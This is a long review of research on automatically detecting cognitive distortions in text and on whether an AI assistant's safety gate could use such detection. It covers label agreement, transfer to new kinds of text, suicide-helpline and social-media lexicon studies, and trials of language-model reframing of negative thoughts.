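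Tauscher and colleagues conclude that the program performed comparably to clinicians, meaning that it agreed with the rater who labelled a message about as well as the two raters agreed with each other. However, the raters' F1 covers messages from nine patients, while the program's covers messages from all 39. Equal scores can also come from different mistakes, since two clinicians may differ mainly over borderline messages while a program may miss some that both would call obvious.

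A bigger problem is that the same patient's messages could appear in both the training and the test data. The number of distortions per patient varied widely (mean 48.5, standard deviation 106.1), so a few patients probably supplied a large share. The program could learn that one patient's favourite expressions, or the name of a landlord they dislike, tend to appear with a distortion. That would raise its score on the same patient's other messages but would not help with new patients. The researchers say the program still needs testing on patients it has not seen.

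### How label disagreement limits a score

Suppose that every message really is distorted or undistorted, and that two clinicians each judge 80% of messages correctly, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

A perfect program would agree with either clinician on 80% of messages, which is more often than the clinicians agree with each other, but it would still appear to be wrong on the other 20%.

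The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for Therapist Q&A, where annotators agreed on whether a text contained a distortion 61% of the time. If each annotator was independently right with probability a, then a² + (1 − a)² = 0.61, and a is about 0.73. A perfect detector would then match one annotator's labels about 73% of the time. The true ceiling could be higher, because the annotators resolved their disagreements by discussion before finalizing the labels, or lower, if they shared misconceptions.

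Shreevastava and Foltz suggest that the 34% agreement on types sets an upper bound on a program's score. The bound isn't strict, for the reason just given, but inconsistent labels do impose some limit. Kolonin and Arinicheva found the sentence "I couldn't handle the workload, I'm bad at my job" twice in an expanded version of the dataset, labelled once as "overgeneralisation" and once as "labelling", so a program that gives one answer per sentence can't get both right.

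A program can also exceed the agreement between clinicians without learning a standard they share. *Identifying Distorted Thinking in Patient-Therapist Text Message Exchanges* (Lybarger, Tauscher and colleagues, 2022) used messages from the same texting trial and added an "unspecified" label, for other distortions and for messages too incoherent to classify. The raters' agreement on this label was no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.01 and an F1 of 0.02, but the programs scored between 0.31 and 0.38. The raters had no shared standard for the programs to learn. More likely, the programs learned one rater's habits, or which patients tended to receive the label, since every patient was in both the training and the test data.

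Saying that a program is "as good as clinicians" therefore describes how well it reproduces labels. A program that judges messages better than the raters could get the same F1 as one that imitates a single rater. To tell the two apart, researchers would need labels from clinicians who did not help create the training data.

### What earlier messages add

Lybarger and colleagues also tested whether a program does better when it is given earlier messages from the conversation. BERT had an F1 of 0.68 for detection when given one message at a time and 0.73 when also given the previous three. The raters' F1 was 0.65. Including more than three previous messages did not improve BERT's score further.

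Some messages are hard to interpret without the rest of the conversation. The program missed the distortion in one patient's message, "Some times they are", until it could see that the therapist had just asked whether the voices the patient heard had ever been wrong. In another exchange, a patient who was nervous about leaving the house wrote "I've never lived here before". The raters, who had read the whole transcript, counted this as a continuation of distorted thinking, though on its own it could be a plain statement of fact.

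Part of the gain from context may have come from the program sometimes flagging a message because the previous ones looked distorted. When a message was distorted, there was a 77% chance of a distortion in the messages just before it. This rose to 87% for the distorted messages that the program got right only with context. Relying on earlier messages could help detect that a user has been thinking this way for a while, but it could also keep triggering a gate after the user has moved on to an unrelated request.

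Context helped most with the common types of distortion. The best detector's F1 for "should" statements stayed at 0.20, although the raters' F1 for them was 0.48 in this study.

### Scores on Therapist Q&A

Most newer methods use the public Therapist Q&A dataset, which makes them a little easier to compare. The best detector by Shreevastava and Foltz converted each question into a numerical summary of its meaning and learned a boundary between distorted and undistorted questions. Its F1 was 0.79. In their data 60.8% of the questions were distorted, so a program that flagged every question would have a precision of 0.608 and a recall of 1:

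F1 = 2 × 0.608 × 1 ÷ (0.608 + 1) = 0.76.

Shreevastava and Foltz don't specify which F1 their 0.79 is, so it is unclear whether it is a good result. If it is the F1 for distorted questions, flagging every question would score almost as well as their best detector and better than their decision trees, which scored 0.64 to 0.67. If it is a weighted average over distorted and undistorted questions, flagging every question would score only 0.46, and 0.79 is a substantial improvement. Later results suggest that programs do learn something from this dataset. *Signs of Struggle* (Kuber, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) reports weighted F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.77 for two fine-tuned models, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

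Programs are much worse at classifying distortions than at detecting them. None of the methods that Shreevastava and Foltz tried exceeded a weighted F1 of 0.30 at identifying the type of distortion. When they gave each question the type of the questions closest to it in meaning, the type was right at most 24% of the time. Similar questions can contain different distortions, since two people can describe the same break-up and distort it in different ways. "Should" statements also contained fewer words such as "should" and "must" than average. In one example, the writer makes a comparison with busier people of the same age and ends with "I am just wasting my time", which implies a rule without stating it.

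| Method | F1 average | F1 for types |
|---|---|---|
| Word and sentence features (Shreevastava and Foltz) | Weighted | At most 0.30 |
| Prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Kim and colleagues) | Weighted | 0.32 |
| Prompted GPT-4o (Kim and colleagues) | Weighted | 0.33 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash (Kim and colleagues) | Weighted | 0.35 |
| Diagnosis of Thought with GPT-4, as cited by Kim and colleagues | Weighted | 0.35 |
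| Multiple-instance method (Kim and colleagues) | Weighted | 0.39 |
| Prompted Qwen 2.5 7B (Kolonin and Arinicheva) | Macro | 0.37 |
| Weighted phrases (Kolonin and Arinicheva) | Macro | 0.38 |

These scores can't be ranked against each other because the tasks differed. Kim and colleagues used only distorted texts and asked for one type per text. Kolonin and Arinicheva allowed several types or none, and under their rules a program that assigned all ten types to every text would score about 0.12. They also report 0.58 for an edited version of their phrase list, but that score is inflated because they built the edited list from models that had been exposed to some of the test texts.

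Some distortions are easier to identify than others. The multiple-instance method scored 0.61 on mind reading but 0.16 on all-or-nothing thinking and on emotional reasoning. These results better support a gate that detects mind reading, so that the assistant can ask "What makes you think she's angry?", than one that needs to recognise emotional reasoning.

The commercial models in the table date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones are far more capable. Rerunning the test with a current model would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret. If the score rose only to 0.45, the remaining disagreements might be the model's mistakes or the annotators'. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* found that models trained on GPT-4's labels score higher, but only when tested against those labels.

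### What happens on a new kind of text

Programs do very well on text that an expert or a language model wrote for the purpose. *Automated detection and classification of cognitive distortions* (Zakreva-Prykolota, De Prisco and colleagues, 2026) used 1,509 distorted thoughts that psychologists wrote in Spanish, each paired with a healthier alternative. A program that counted words and word pairs detected the distorted thoughts with an F1 of 0.93, and another simple program scored 0.84 at sorting them into ten types. Kolonin and Arinicheva's score for classifying types rose from 0.38 to 0.85 when they switched from Therapist Q&A to a version with 2,000 added texts by ChatGPT, most likely because the synthetic texts are much easier to label.

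Shickel and colleagues found a similar gap between two sources of text. They trained and tested a separate model on each source, although Shreevastava and Foltz describe the result as one model losing accuracy on new data. The weighted F1 was 0.68 on crowd workers' recollections and 0.45 on patients' journals. The journal set was also smaller, with 1,164 passages against 7,666, and some types of distortion hardly occurred in it. The journal model never correctly identified blaming, personalisation or labelling. Training a model on the recollections first and then on the journals was a better test of transfer, and it brought no significant improvement.

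Kuber and colleagues tested transfer by training a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on Therapist Q&A and running it on posts from De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch support organisation with a forum for people aged 8 to 18. Two annotators labelled 100 posts with a kappa of 0.52, which rose to 0.88 after they discussed their disagreements. One of them then labelled another 350 alone.

The model had a weighted F1 of 0.74 on the English texts and 0.73 on a machine translation of them into Dutch. On the teenagers' posts it scored 0.54, compared with 0.52 for random guessing. Because translation had barely lowered the score, the researchers attribute the drop to the teenagers' writing, which was less reflective and gave less background. Different annotators had also labelled the posts, and some of the drop may come from differences in what they counted as distorted.

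Neither prompting nor rewriting the training texts solved the problem. Llama 3.1, a freely downloadable model from Meta, scored 0.39 with a short prompt and 0.46 with definitions and examples. Training on English texts that Llama had rewritten in the style of a Dutch teenager gave a score of 0.49.

Training on some of the real posts helped, but only with the right method. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of the English texts and the posts scored 0.46. The best method scored 0.73. It added small disturbances during training that made it harder for the model to distinguish the two sources, which pushed it towards signs of distortion that the adults and teenagers shared. A developer who moves a detector to a new group of users should therefore expect to need labelled messages from that group, and perhaps extra engineering.

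### Messages to an assistant

Messages to an assistant can be long and cover any subject, and most are not about feelings. A user may paste in a contract, a short story or an angry email from someone else. The text messages in the study by Lybarger and colleagues averaged about 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Kuber and colleagues used XLM-RoBERTa to process only the first 512 tokens of each text. Current large models can process much longer texts, but none of the scores above measures how well they find a distorted thought in the middle of one.

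*Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (Anikejeva and Sirts, 2026) reports the nearest test on ordinary subjects. The researchers ran two detectors on about 2.15 million Reddit posts from which posts about mental health had been removed. The first, a marker lexicon, matched at least one phrase in 57.7% of the posts, and 29.8% still counted as distorted when the researchers required more matches than is typical. The second, a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on Therapist Q&A, flagged 3.1%.

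The two detectors' rates, one post in three and one in 32, can't both be right, but nobody labelled the posts, so it is impossible to tell which is closer to the truth. RoBERTa had a detection F1 of 0.75 on Therapist Q&A questions held out from training. That score doesn't show how often it would flag posts about football or graphics cards, or how often those flags would be correct. Even on the held-out questions, its macro F1 for distortion types was only 0.07 to 0.08, and Anikejeva and Sirts advise against relying on it to identify types in an individual's writing.

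Two other datasets look more like conversations with an assistant. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* has expert labels on 2,499 counselling dialogues, averaging 33 turns. GPT-4o removed the dialogues in which it found no distortion before the experts labelled the rest. The researchers checked 200 of the remaining dialogues and found a distortion in 94%. The dataset therefore has almost no undistorted dialogues for measuring how often a program flags a distortion that isn't there, which is what a developer of a general assistant would most need to know.

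*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses about 391,000 messages from the real chatbot logs of 19 users, mostly with GPT-4o. Its labels cover delusional thinking and chatbot behaviour such as flattery, but not cognitive distortions. It still shows that researchers can obtain and label such logs, at least from a few users with serious problems.

For an assistant, the fall to near chance on the Dutch forum is a better guide than any of the high scores, because it shows how far performance can drop when the writers change. Correcting the drop would also take more labelled data than the 450 posts Kuber and colleagues used, which came from a forum where young people discuss their troubles. If only 3.1% of an assistant's messages were distorted, a random sample of 450 would contain about 14 distorted ones, too few to train a detector or to measure how many it misses.

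## Whether distorted language shows who is at risk

In most studies, people with depression use distorted language more often than other people, but the difference is usually small. Most of this research measures depression or anxiety, not danger, and compares groups using hundreds or thousands of posts from each person. A gate has to classify one user, often from one message.

A link between distorted language and depression can mean three things. Depressed people may use more distorted language on average (a group difference), a person's writing may reveal whether they are depressed (individual prediction), or a person's writing may become more distorted when they feel worse (change over time). A group difference is poor grounds for a gate, just as a cough is poor evidence that someone smokes, even though smokers cough more than non-smokers on average. A gate depends on individual prediction,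 and also on change over time if it is meant to detect that a user is getting worse.

### The list of 241 phrases

Much of this research uses the marker lexicon that Bathina et al. published in 2021. A panel of psychologists proposed phrases of one to five words and kept only those that every member accepted as a building block of some distortion. They left out words about depression itself, such as those for tiredness or poor sleep, because they wanted to capture a way of thinking rather than a topic. Rutter, Edinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression* that "I am a" is on the list because it is hard to label yourself without it.

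A message counts as a match if it contains at least one phrase from the list, however many it contains and whatever it is about. A person's score is then

prevalence = messages with at least one match ÷ all messages.

Someone who sends 40 messages, nine of which contain a match, scores 22.5%. "I never do anything right" and "I've never been to Spain" both count as matches. Longer messages are more likely to match, and the score doesn't adjust for length because it counts messages rather than words.

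These false matches don't necessarily invalidate a comparison of large groups. If both groups write undistorted sentences with "never" equally often, the false matches raise both groups' scores by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. But a single match in one message is unreliable, because the program can't distinguish a false match from a distorted sentence.

Bathina et al. compared Twitter users who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis of depression with a random sample of users. The study covered over 6 million tweets from 7,349 accounts, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. The depressed group used phrases typical of distorted thinking more often, and later papers by the same team report that neither pronouns such as "I" and "me" nor openly sad words explained the difference.

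### Chats with a suicide helpline

Suicide helpline chats are a more direct place to look for signs of risk. Ten Thij and colleagues applied a Dutch version of the lexicon to 71,148 chats held by the Dutch helpline 113 between July 2017 and June 2021. The chats contained about 3.3 million messages from help seekers and about 3.0 million from counsellors. Four bilingual speakers translated the list and two CBT experts checked it. It grew to 265 entries because Dutch grammar often needs several versions of a phrase. Some entries allow other words in the middle, so "I" followed later by "never" is a match.

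The researchers wanted to compare suicidal help seekers with less suicidal ones, but the pre-chat questionnaire didn't separate the two groups well enough. The researchers used the counsellors as the comparison group instead.

Markers of cognitive distortions appeared in 22.2% of help seekers' messages and 13.8% of counsellors' messages. Most matches were all-or-nothing phrases, which appeared in 13% of help seekers' messages and 7% of counsellors'. The largest relative differences were in rarer types. Personalising phrases were 20 times as common among help seekers as among counsellors, emotional reasoning almost eight times and mental filtering four and a half times. Mind reading, fortune telling, and magnification and minimisation were not more common among help seekers.

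The ratio of 20 is less striking given the phrases that count as personalising. The Dutch list includes "my fault", but also "because I" and "because my", so a help seeker who writes "I'm at home because I lost my job" matches it. Counsellors seldom explain their own lives in these chats, so they have little reason to write "because I". The phrase "but I feel" causes a similar problem for emotional reasoning. The mind-reading list includes "you think" and "you know", which a counsellor might write when repeating back what someone has said, and this may be why help seekers didn't score higher on it. Translation also adds some false matches. For example, "I live alone" counts as all-or-nothing thinking because the Dutch word *alleen* means both "only" and "alone".

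ten Thij and colleagues consider it unlikely that talking about oneself explains their result, since pronouns did not explain the earlier result on Twitter. But the Twitter study compared people who were all writing on their own accounts. In a helpline chat, one person's job is to keep the conversation on the other. The researchers also mention two ways in which counsellors are unusual. Their training may teach them to avoid distorted language, which would widen the gap, and they may copy a help seeker's phrasing to build rapport, which would narrow it.

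### How far apart the groups are

The study therefore also compared help seekers' messages with 4.6 million tweets by 4,829 users living in larger Dutch towns and cities, and with about 230 million Dutch sentences from ordinary websites. In this table, the figures for help seekers, Twitter users and counsellors are averages over individual chats or users, so those for help seekers and counsellors differ slightly from the shares of all messages given above. The figure for web sentences is a share of the whole collection.

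| Source | Share with a marker | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Help seekers, per chat | 22.8% | 11.9 points |
| Web sentences, all together | 20.8% | – |
| Twitter users, per user | 19.2% | 10.7 points |
| Counsellors, per chat | 13.5% | 7.5 points |

Help seekers' messages contained markers only slightly more often than sentences from ordinary websites did. To see how well the score separates people, the gap between two averages has to be set against the spread within each group. Cohen's d does this by dividing the difference in means by a typical standard deviation. For help seekers and Twitter users,

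d = (0.228 − 0.192) ÷ √((0.119² + 0.107²) ÷ 2) = 0.036 ÷ 0.113 = 0.32.

The paper's table lists 0.031 for this comparison. That looks like a misplaced decimal point, because the method that reproduces the table's other two values gives about 0.3.

A value of d converts into a more intuitive number, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen help seeker scores higher than a randomly chosen Twitter user. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve,

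AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The same calculation works for every pair of groups.

| Comparison | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Help seekers and counsellors | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Twitter users and counsellors | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Help seekers and Twitter users | 0.32 | 0.59 |

(The paper gives a d of 0.74 for Twitter users and counsellors because it weights the two standard deviations by group size.)

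The markers distinguish Twitter users from counsellors better than they distinguish people contacting a suicide helpline from Twitter users. Counsellors score low, so almost any group looks distorted beside them, and the middle row is not evidence that Dutch Twitter users are in danger. The lexicon looks like a fairly useful test for suicidal people when they are compared with counsellors, but it does only a little better than chance when they are compared with Twitter users.

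An assistant's users are more like the general public than like helpline counsellors, so 0.59 is the more relevant figure. Twitter users are still not an ideal stand-in, because people argue and exaggerate on Twitter, the researchers found this group through a collection of tweets about COVID-19, and about two thirds of the group were men. It is unknown how help seekers would compare with people asking an assistant for recipes or help with a spreadsheet.

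If a developer flagged everyone who used a marker in more than 30% of their messages, that would flag about 27% of help seekers and about 16% of Twitter users, assuming these shares follow a bell curve in each group. A single message is even weaker evidence. A help seeker's message has a 22.8% chance of containing a marker and a Twitter user's has a 19.2% chance, so a match raises the odds that the writer is a help seeker by a factor of only 1.19. Such a weak signal is much less useful for an assistant than for a helpline, because a much smaller share of an assistant's users are in crisis.

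ten Thij and colleagues read their results more favourably. They describe the prevalence of markers among help seekers as "exceptionally high", while also noting that the averages for help seekers, Twitter users and web text were very close. They point out that more help seekers than Twitter users had very high scores, which is true, but "exceptionally high" is hard to reconcile with 20.8% for web sentences. They acknowledge that a matching phrase doesn't prove that a thought is distorted, and they want to check the lexicon against human labels. They also argue that false matches are equally likely in every group. The phrase "because I" suggests otherwise.

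The researchers suggest showing counsellors important changes in a help seeker's language during a chat, but the study did not examine such changes. They don't want to diagnose individuals or replace counsellors with chatbots.

### A dispute over books

The choice of comparison texts also caused an argument about historical trends. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions* (2021), Johan Bollen, who helped create the lexicon, and colleagues searched for its phrases in more than 14 million books from the past 125 years. They reported that the phrases became less common or held steady for most of the 20th century, then surged above their levels during both world wars. They suggested that economic change, new technology and social media might be involved.

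In *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) argued that the surge came from the makeup of the Google Books collection, which they said contains more fiction from 2000 onwards. If novels use phrases such as "I never" more than other books do, adding novels will raise the count even if nobody's thinking has changed.

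Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) replied in *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language*. They agreed that the phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. But they calculated that the growth of fiction would have raised the count by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they had found. When they removed all the books in Google's fiction collection, the curve hardly changed.

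The subtraction is a good answer to the point about fiction if Google has labelled most of the fiction correctly. It doesn't rule out other changes in the mix of books Google collected, so the cause of the surge remains uncertain. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* (2021), another study of Google Books, acknowledges that the sample varies with Google's policy, library policies, editorial practice and the popularity of genres.

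Even a real surge in distorted language across a society's books wouldn't help an assistant judge one user. The 43% matters more for a gate, because it shows how strongly the lexicon's results depend on the type of text. A user who pastes in a novel chapter for editing could score as more distorted than one who describes a bad week in plain prose.

### Links with symptoms

Researchers can avoid choosing a comparison group by asking whether people with worse symptoms use more distorted language. Rutter, Edinger and colleagues (2025) gave anxiety and depression questionnaires to 537 American Twitter users and searched their almost one million tweets for markers from the English lexicon. Users with more severe symptoms tended to use markers more often, but the correlation with what the two questionnaires had in common was a tiny 0.089, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Symptom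 severity and marker use therefore shared less than 1% of their variation (the square of the correlation). The researchers expected a small effect, since the subject of a post and the time of year also affect its wording.

In 2026 Rutter and colleagues tested the lexicon on people aged 50 and over, using posts from 210 users of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, and 688 users of Reddit. Marker use had no relationship with current symptoms on either site. On Bluesky, people who had ever been diagnosed with depression used fewer markers than people who had not (a correlation of −0.17), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for age and sex. On Reddit there was no difference. The team includes several of the lexicon's creators, who had reason to hope for a different result. The symptom questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks,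 while the posts could be years old, so the study could easily have missed a link with current symptoms. That doesn't explain why people with a history of depression didn't use more markers than others, as they had on Twitter.

Studies of detectors trained on labelled examples have found stronger links. Varadarajan, Lahnala and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Language-based Distortion Detection to Mental Health Outcomes*, trained a detector on the Therapist Q&A dataset and ran it on new text, including transcripts of clinical interviews with 536 psychiatric outpatients. The share of sentences it flagged correlated at 0.34 with clinicians' ratings of internalising problems, which include depression and anxiety, and at 0.35 with ratings of disinhibition, which covers impulsive and careless behaviour. A high score may therefore reflect psychiatric problems in general more than depression in particular.

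The second set came from 587 American service workers, who wrote a few sentences up to three times a day about how they were feeling. The correlation was 0.46 with depressed mood, or about a fifth of the variation, which is large for this kind of research. It was 0.28 with a separate depression measure. But people who feel low often say so when asked how they feel, so a program that only recognised sad wording could produce the same correlation with mood. The study did not compare its detectors with such a program.

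*Validating the architecture of cognitive distortions in Russian discourse* (Gajniyarov, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lalk and colleagues that also linked the frequency of distortions in therapy transcripts to the severity of depression. Gajniyarov's own study is much larger but did not measure symptoms. It used two language models to label 249,414 Russian texts, mostly comments on YouTube psychology channels, and examined which distortions occur together. All-or-nothing thinking and catastrophising appeared in the same comment about twice as often as expected by chance.

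Gajniyarov dropped the texts without a valid distortion label, only about 4% of the total, so the models had found a distortion in nearly every comment. Many may well have contained one, since the comments were long and often personal, but a sign that appears in about 96% of texts can't show which writers need help.

### Predicting one person's diagnosis

Wang and colleagues machine-translated C2D2, their dataset of invented thoughts in Chinese, into English and trained a detector on it. They then ran the detector on tweets from 477 people with depression, 396 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 873 others. It flagged an average of 13% of posts from the depression group, 8% from the PTSD group and 3% from the others.

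They then tested whether distortions help a program classify individual users. The basic version read a user's posting history. The extended version also received the share of posts flagged as distorted and read those posts a second time. These additions raised the F1 score from 0.73 to 0.79 for depression on Twitter, from 0.74 to 0.85 for PTSD, and from 0.59 to 0.65 for depression on Reddit.

This is evidence that a program can predict depression in individuals, and the gains are large enough to be useful. It's less clear that distortions caused them. The extended program got a second look at selected posts, and selecting the saddest ones might have helped just as much. The Twitter users also had more than 2,000 posts each on average, whereas a new user of an assistant may have written three sentences. The program was predicting a diagnosis of depression, but most people with that diagnosis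 are not in immediate danger, and someone without it may be.

### Change in one person over time

An assistant that remembers past conversations could compare a user's messages with that user's earlier ones, which would remove the effect of differences in personal style. Someone who habitually writes "literally never" would then stand out only by writing it more than usual. But the evidence that distorted language rises and falls with a person's mood is limited and partly contradictory.

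Varadarajan and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between how distorted a service worker's diary entries were and how depressed that worker felt at the time. A second detector, trained on a wider mix of examples, produced an average correlation of 0.12. The researchers did not report whether these averages were statistically significant.

For some types of distortion, the correlation with depression changed direction when measured within one person instead of between people. People who used more labelling were more depressed on average (a correlation of 0.26), but the same person tended to use more labelling when they felt less depressed (−0.23). "Should" statements had a correlation of 0.32 between people and about zero within them. A developer who used the correlations between people to track one user's mood would mistake an increase in labelling for a sign of worsening depression.

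Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*. They used a different word list, with terms such as "always", "never" and "completely". For two weeks, 144 German-speaking adults recorded themselves three times a day, talking about their mood and how they were coping with it. A third had depression, a third had milder symptoms and a third had never been depressed.

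Absolutist words made up 2.12% of the words spoken by the depressed group and 1.60% of those spoken by the never-depressed group. Given the reported standard deviations, this difference corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66. Within the same person, however, more absolutist words in a recording with a negative tone were associated with a less depressed mood at that moment, but predicted a more depressed mood about 12 to 24 hours later.

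Bauer and colleagues suggest that sweeping statements bring brief relief but keep depression going. That is possible, but the delayed effect is very small. They estimate that someone whose use of absolutist words rose from 2% to 4% would rate their mood about 0.04 points worse on an 11-point scale. The most common word on the list, *ganz*, can mean either "whole" or "quite", so some of the counted words were not absolutist.

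People who used more absolutist words had more severe depression at the end of the two weeks. But once the analysis included each person's severity at the start, word use did not significantly improve the prediction. Severity had hardly changed over that time, so there was little change to predict.

A gate would have to pass a similar check that uses explicit crisis signals instead of starting severity. The helpline study can't provide this check because everyone in it had already contacted a suicide helpline. The symptom studies can't either, because they didn't record who later attempted suicide or had another emergency.

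## Whether responding to a distortion helps the user

Even a perfect distortion detector would be useful only if the assistant's responses to the distortions it found helped the user. People who choose to work on a negative thought with an AI tool often report feeling better afterwards. There is much less evidence on whether users benefit when an assistant responds to a distortion they didn't ask about.

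### How a therapist questions a thought

A CBT therapist starts by drawing out the thought. People often don't notice such thoughts because they arise automatically, as *Examining the Effects of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With a Virtual Agent* explains.

Suppose a client dreads going back to work after giving a presentation. The therapist asks what went through her mind, and she answers, "My manager thinks I'm useless." The therapist asks what she bases that on. She recalls that her manager looked at his phone twice, but also that he invited her to present again next month. She may then say that she was only guessing what he thought. The therapist can ask her which pattern on the list this resembles, so that she recognises mind reading the next time she does it.

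Several CBT chatbots, including Woebot and Youper, use prompts similar to therapists' Socratic questioning, such as "Is there evidence for that belief?", according to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. The review also cites a study in which users' depression eased as their distortions declined. That study did not formally test whether the decline in distortions caused the improvement, and feeling better may also reduce distortions.

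A program that responds "This is mind reading" labels the client's thought before anyone has looked at the evidence. Even when the label is right, the client doesn't get to practice finding the pattern herself.

### Reframing a thought with a language model

Two studies led by Ashish Sharma at the University of Washington tested whether a language model can help people reframe negative thoughts by replacing them with more balanced ones. Both ran on the website of Mental Health America, a US organisation that offers screening tests and self-help tools.

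*Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 15 mental health practitioners and clinical psychology students wrote 600 reframes of negative thoughts. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote new ones using these as examples. Over a month, 2,067 adult visitors to a website described a situation and a negative thought, and the site showed them reframes.

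In one experiment, visitors chose among reframes that differed in a single quality. They picked highly empathic reframes 39.7% of the time and less empathic ones 25.5%. They preferred specific reframes to generic ones (39.2% versus 27.4%) and chose very positive reframes less often than less positive ones (29.6% versus 38.3%).

A cheerful reframe can repeat the distortion it is meant to correct. In one of the researchers' examples, a person loses a programming contest and thinks, "I'll never become a successful programmer". The reply "I will surely become a successful programmer" is still fortune telling. "I don't know what the future will bring" corrects the distortion without naming it.

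In another experiment, each visitor rated one reframe from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Reframes that addressed a distortion scored 3.39, and the others scored 3.19. The gap was slightly larger for specificity, with more specific reframes scoring 3.42 and less specific ones 3.12. Both gaps are small and may partly reflect the thoughts rather than the reframes, since some thoughts are easier to answer well. Every visitor received a reframe, so the study can't show whether a reframe is better than nothing. It did not measure clinical outcomes, and people were told not to use the tool if they were suicidal.

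The larger study is Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*. Visitors aged 13 and over went through five steps:

1. They wrote down the thought.
2. They described the situation behind it.
3. They named their emotion and rated its strength from 1 to 10.
4. They chose the distortions that seemed to fit, from a list that GPT-3 had ranked by likelihood.
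5. They wrote a reframe, starting from the model's suggestions if they wished.

GPT-3's first choice of distortion matched the reference label only 63% of the time. A wrong guess did little harm in this design because users could ignore it and pick another type. They would not be able to do so if a gate showed them only its first choice.

Of 43,347 people who agreed to take part, 15,531 finished. The main results on emotion come from 1,922 of them. Their negative emotion weakened in 67.6% of cases, stayed the same in 24.6% and intensified in 7.8%, usually by one point. The average drop was 1.9 points. If the same proportion of all finishers improved, and nobody who dropped out did, about 24% of those who started felt better (0.358 × 0.676). The true figure could be higher, since many dropouts may also have benefited.

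The figures compare ratings before and after, with no untreated group. People tend to open such a tool when they feel especially bad, and strong feelings often fade on their own. People who started above 7 out of 10 improved by 2.13 points, compared with 0.95 for the rest, even though they rated their reframes as less helpful. Some of their improvement may have had little to do with the reframe.

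Sharma and colleagues did randomise people between versions of the tool. The table shows these comparisons, with the version that included the feature first.

| Feature | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the situation | 1,636 | Helpfulness 3.31 against 3.22 |
| Describing the emotion | 4,016 | Belief in the reframe 3.72 against 3.87 |
| Definitions, examples and tips for each distortion | 1,850 | No significant difference |
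| Asking for a more practical, personal or supportive reframe | 2,165 | Emotion fell by 2.19 points against 1.77 |
| Simpler wording, ages 13–14 | 148 | Helpfulness 3.17 against 2.77 |
| Simpler wording, ages 15–17 | 174 | Helpfulness 3.19 against 2.76 |
| Simpler wording, adults | 760 | No significant difference |

The third row is the closest comparison for whether naming distortions helps. Explaining the distortions made no measurable difference, even to how much people felt they had learned. That trial varied the explanations, so it didn't test whether the labels themselves help. Asking about emotions may have backfired because the model didn't use the answers when it wrote its suggestions.

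Participants under 18 rated their reframes as less helpful than participants did on average (2.87 against 3.19). The gains from simpler wording suggest that the language was part of the problem. An assistant could easily adjust its wording if it knew or could guess the user's age.

The tool also worked less well for people with hopeless thoughts such as "I will never be better", who are among those a safety gate would be meant to reach. Their emotion fell by 1.11 points, compared with an average of 1.89, and they rated helpfulness at 2.66. This group had only 70 people. The researchers also compared 16 topics on five outcomes, so about four of the 80 comparisons would look significant by chance. But people with hopeless thoughts did significantly worse on all five outcomes, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

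A reframe can also fail to help when the problem is real. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of how people experience AI reframes, one participant's difficulty was outside his control. The AI suggested that he could find ways to stay connected and supported, and he dismissed this as "empty talk".

Everyone in Sharma's studies had gone to a mental health website and chosen to work on a thought. A gate would apply to people who had asked for a cover letter or a recipe, and some of them would object to being corrected. The results are better evidence for offering an exercise like this than for starting one unasked.

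### Matching the reply to the distortion

A more elaborate gate could choose a different reply for each distortion type. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* describes a system trained to do this. Its dialogues, taken from three Chinese-language collections, were partly synthetic and partly drawn from earlier research with human participants. The experts who labelled them agreed more closely on intensity (kappa 0.78) and risk (0.85) than on distortion type (0.73).

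The researchers' table pairs each type of distortion with a preferred strategy. For catastrophising, the counsellor plans for the worst case. For personalisation, the counsellor divides responsibility among all the causes, and for a "should" statement, the counsellor weighs the costs and benefits of the rule. Mild distortions call for listening and severe ones for more active questioning of the thought.

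The researchers then trained a program to choose strategies in simulated conversations, with software playing both the counsellor and the person seeking help. They rewarded it for following the table, for apparent improvement in the simulated person and for putting safety first. GPT-4o wrote replies using the chosen strategies, and the researchers trained smaller models on them.

GPT-4o and three psychology postgraduates rated the results on five-point scales. The human raters did not know which model had written each reply. Their agreement was 0.61, so the 0.73 does not measure how well they agreed on what makes a good reply. They gave one model, Qwen3-8B, 2.07 for guidance on distortions before training and 3.46 after. Its empathy score rose from 3.75 to 4.30.

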